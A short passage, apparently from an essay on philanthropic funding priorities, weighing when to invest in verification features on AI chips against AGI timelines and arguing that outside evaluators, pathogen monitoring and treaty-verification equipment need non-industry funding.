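Of these steps, chip features are the one whose ranking depends most on when AGI arrives. Someone who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive by 2028 should drop them and fund inspection methods that work with existing chips. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s could wait a few years for better designs. The case for starting work on chip features now is strongest for people who think AGI is likely to arrive in the 2030s, or who are too uncertain to rule that out.

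A step that has to start now may not need the foundation's money. AI companies can pay for their own security and have good commercial reasons to do so. Outside evaluators need funding from someone other than the companies. There is little profit in monitoring sewage for unknown viruses or in building verification equipment for a treaty that doesn't exist.
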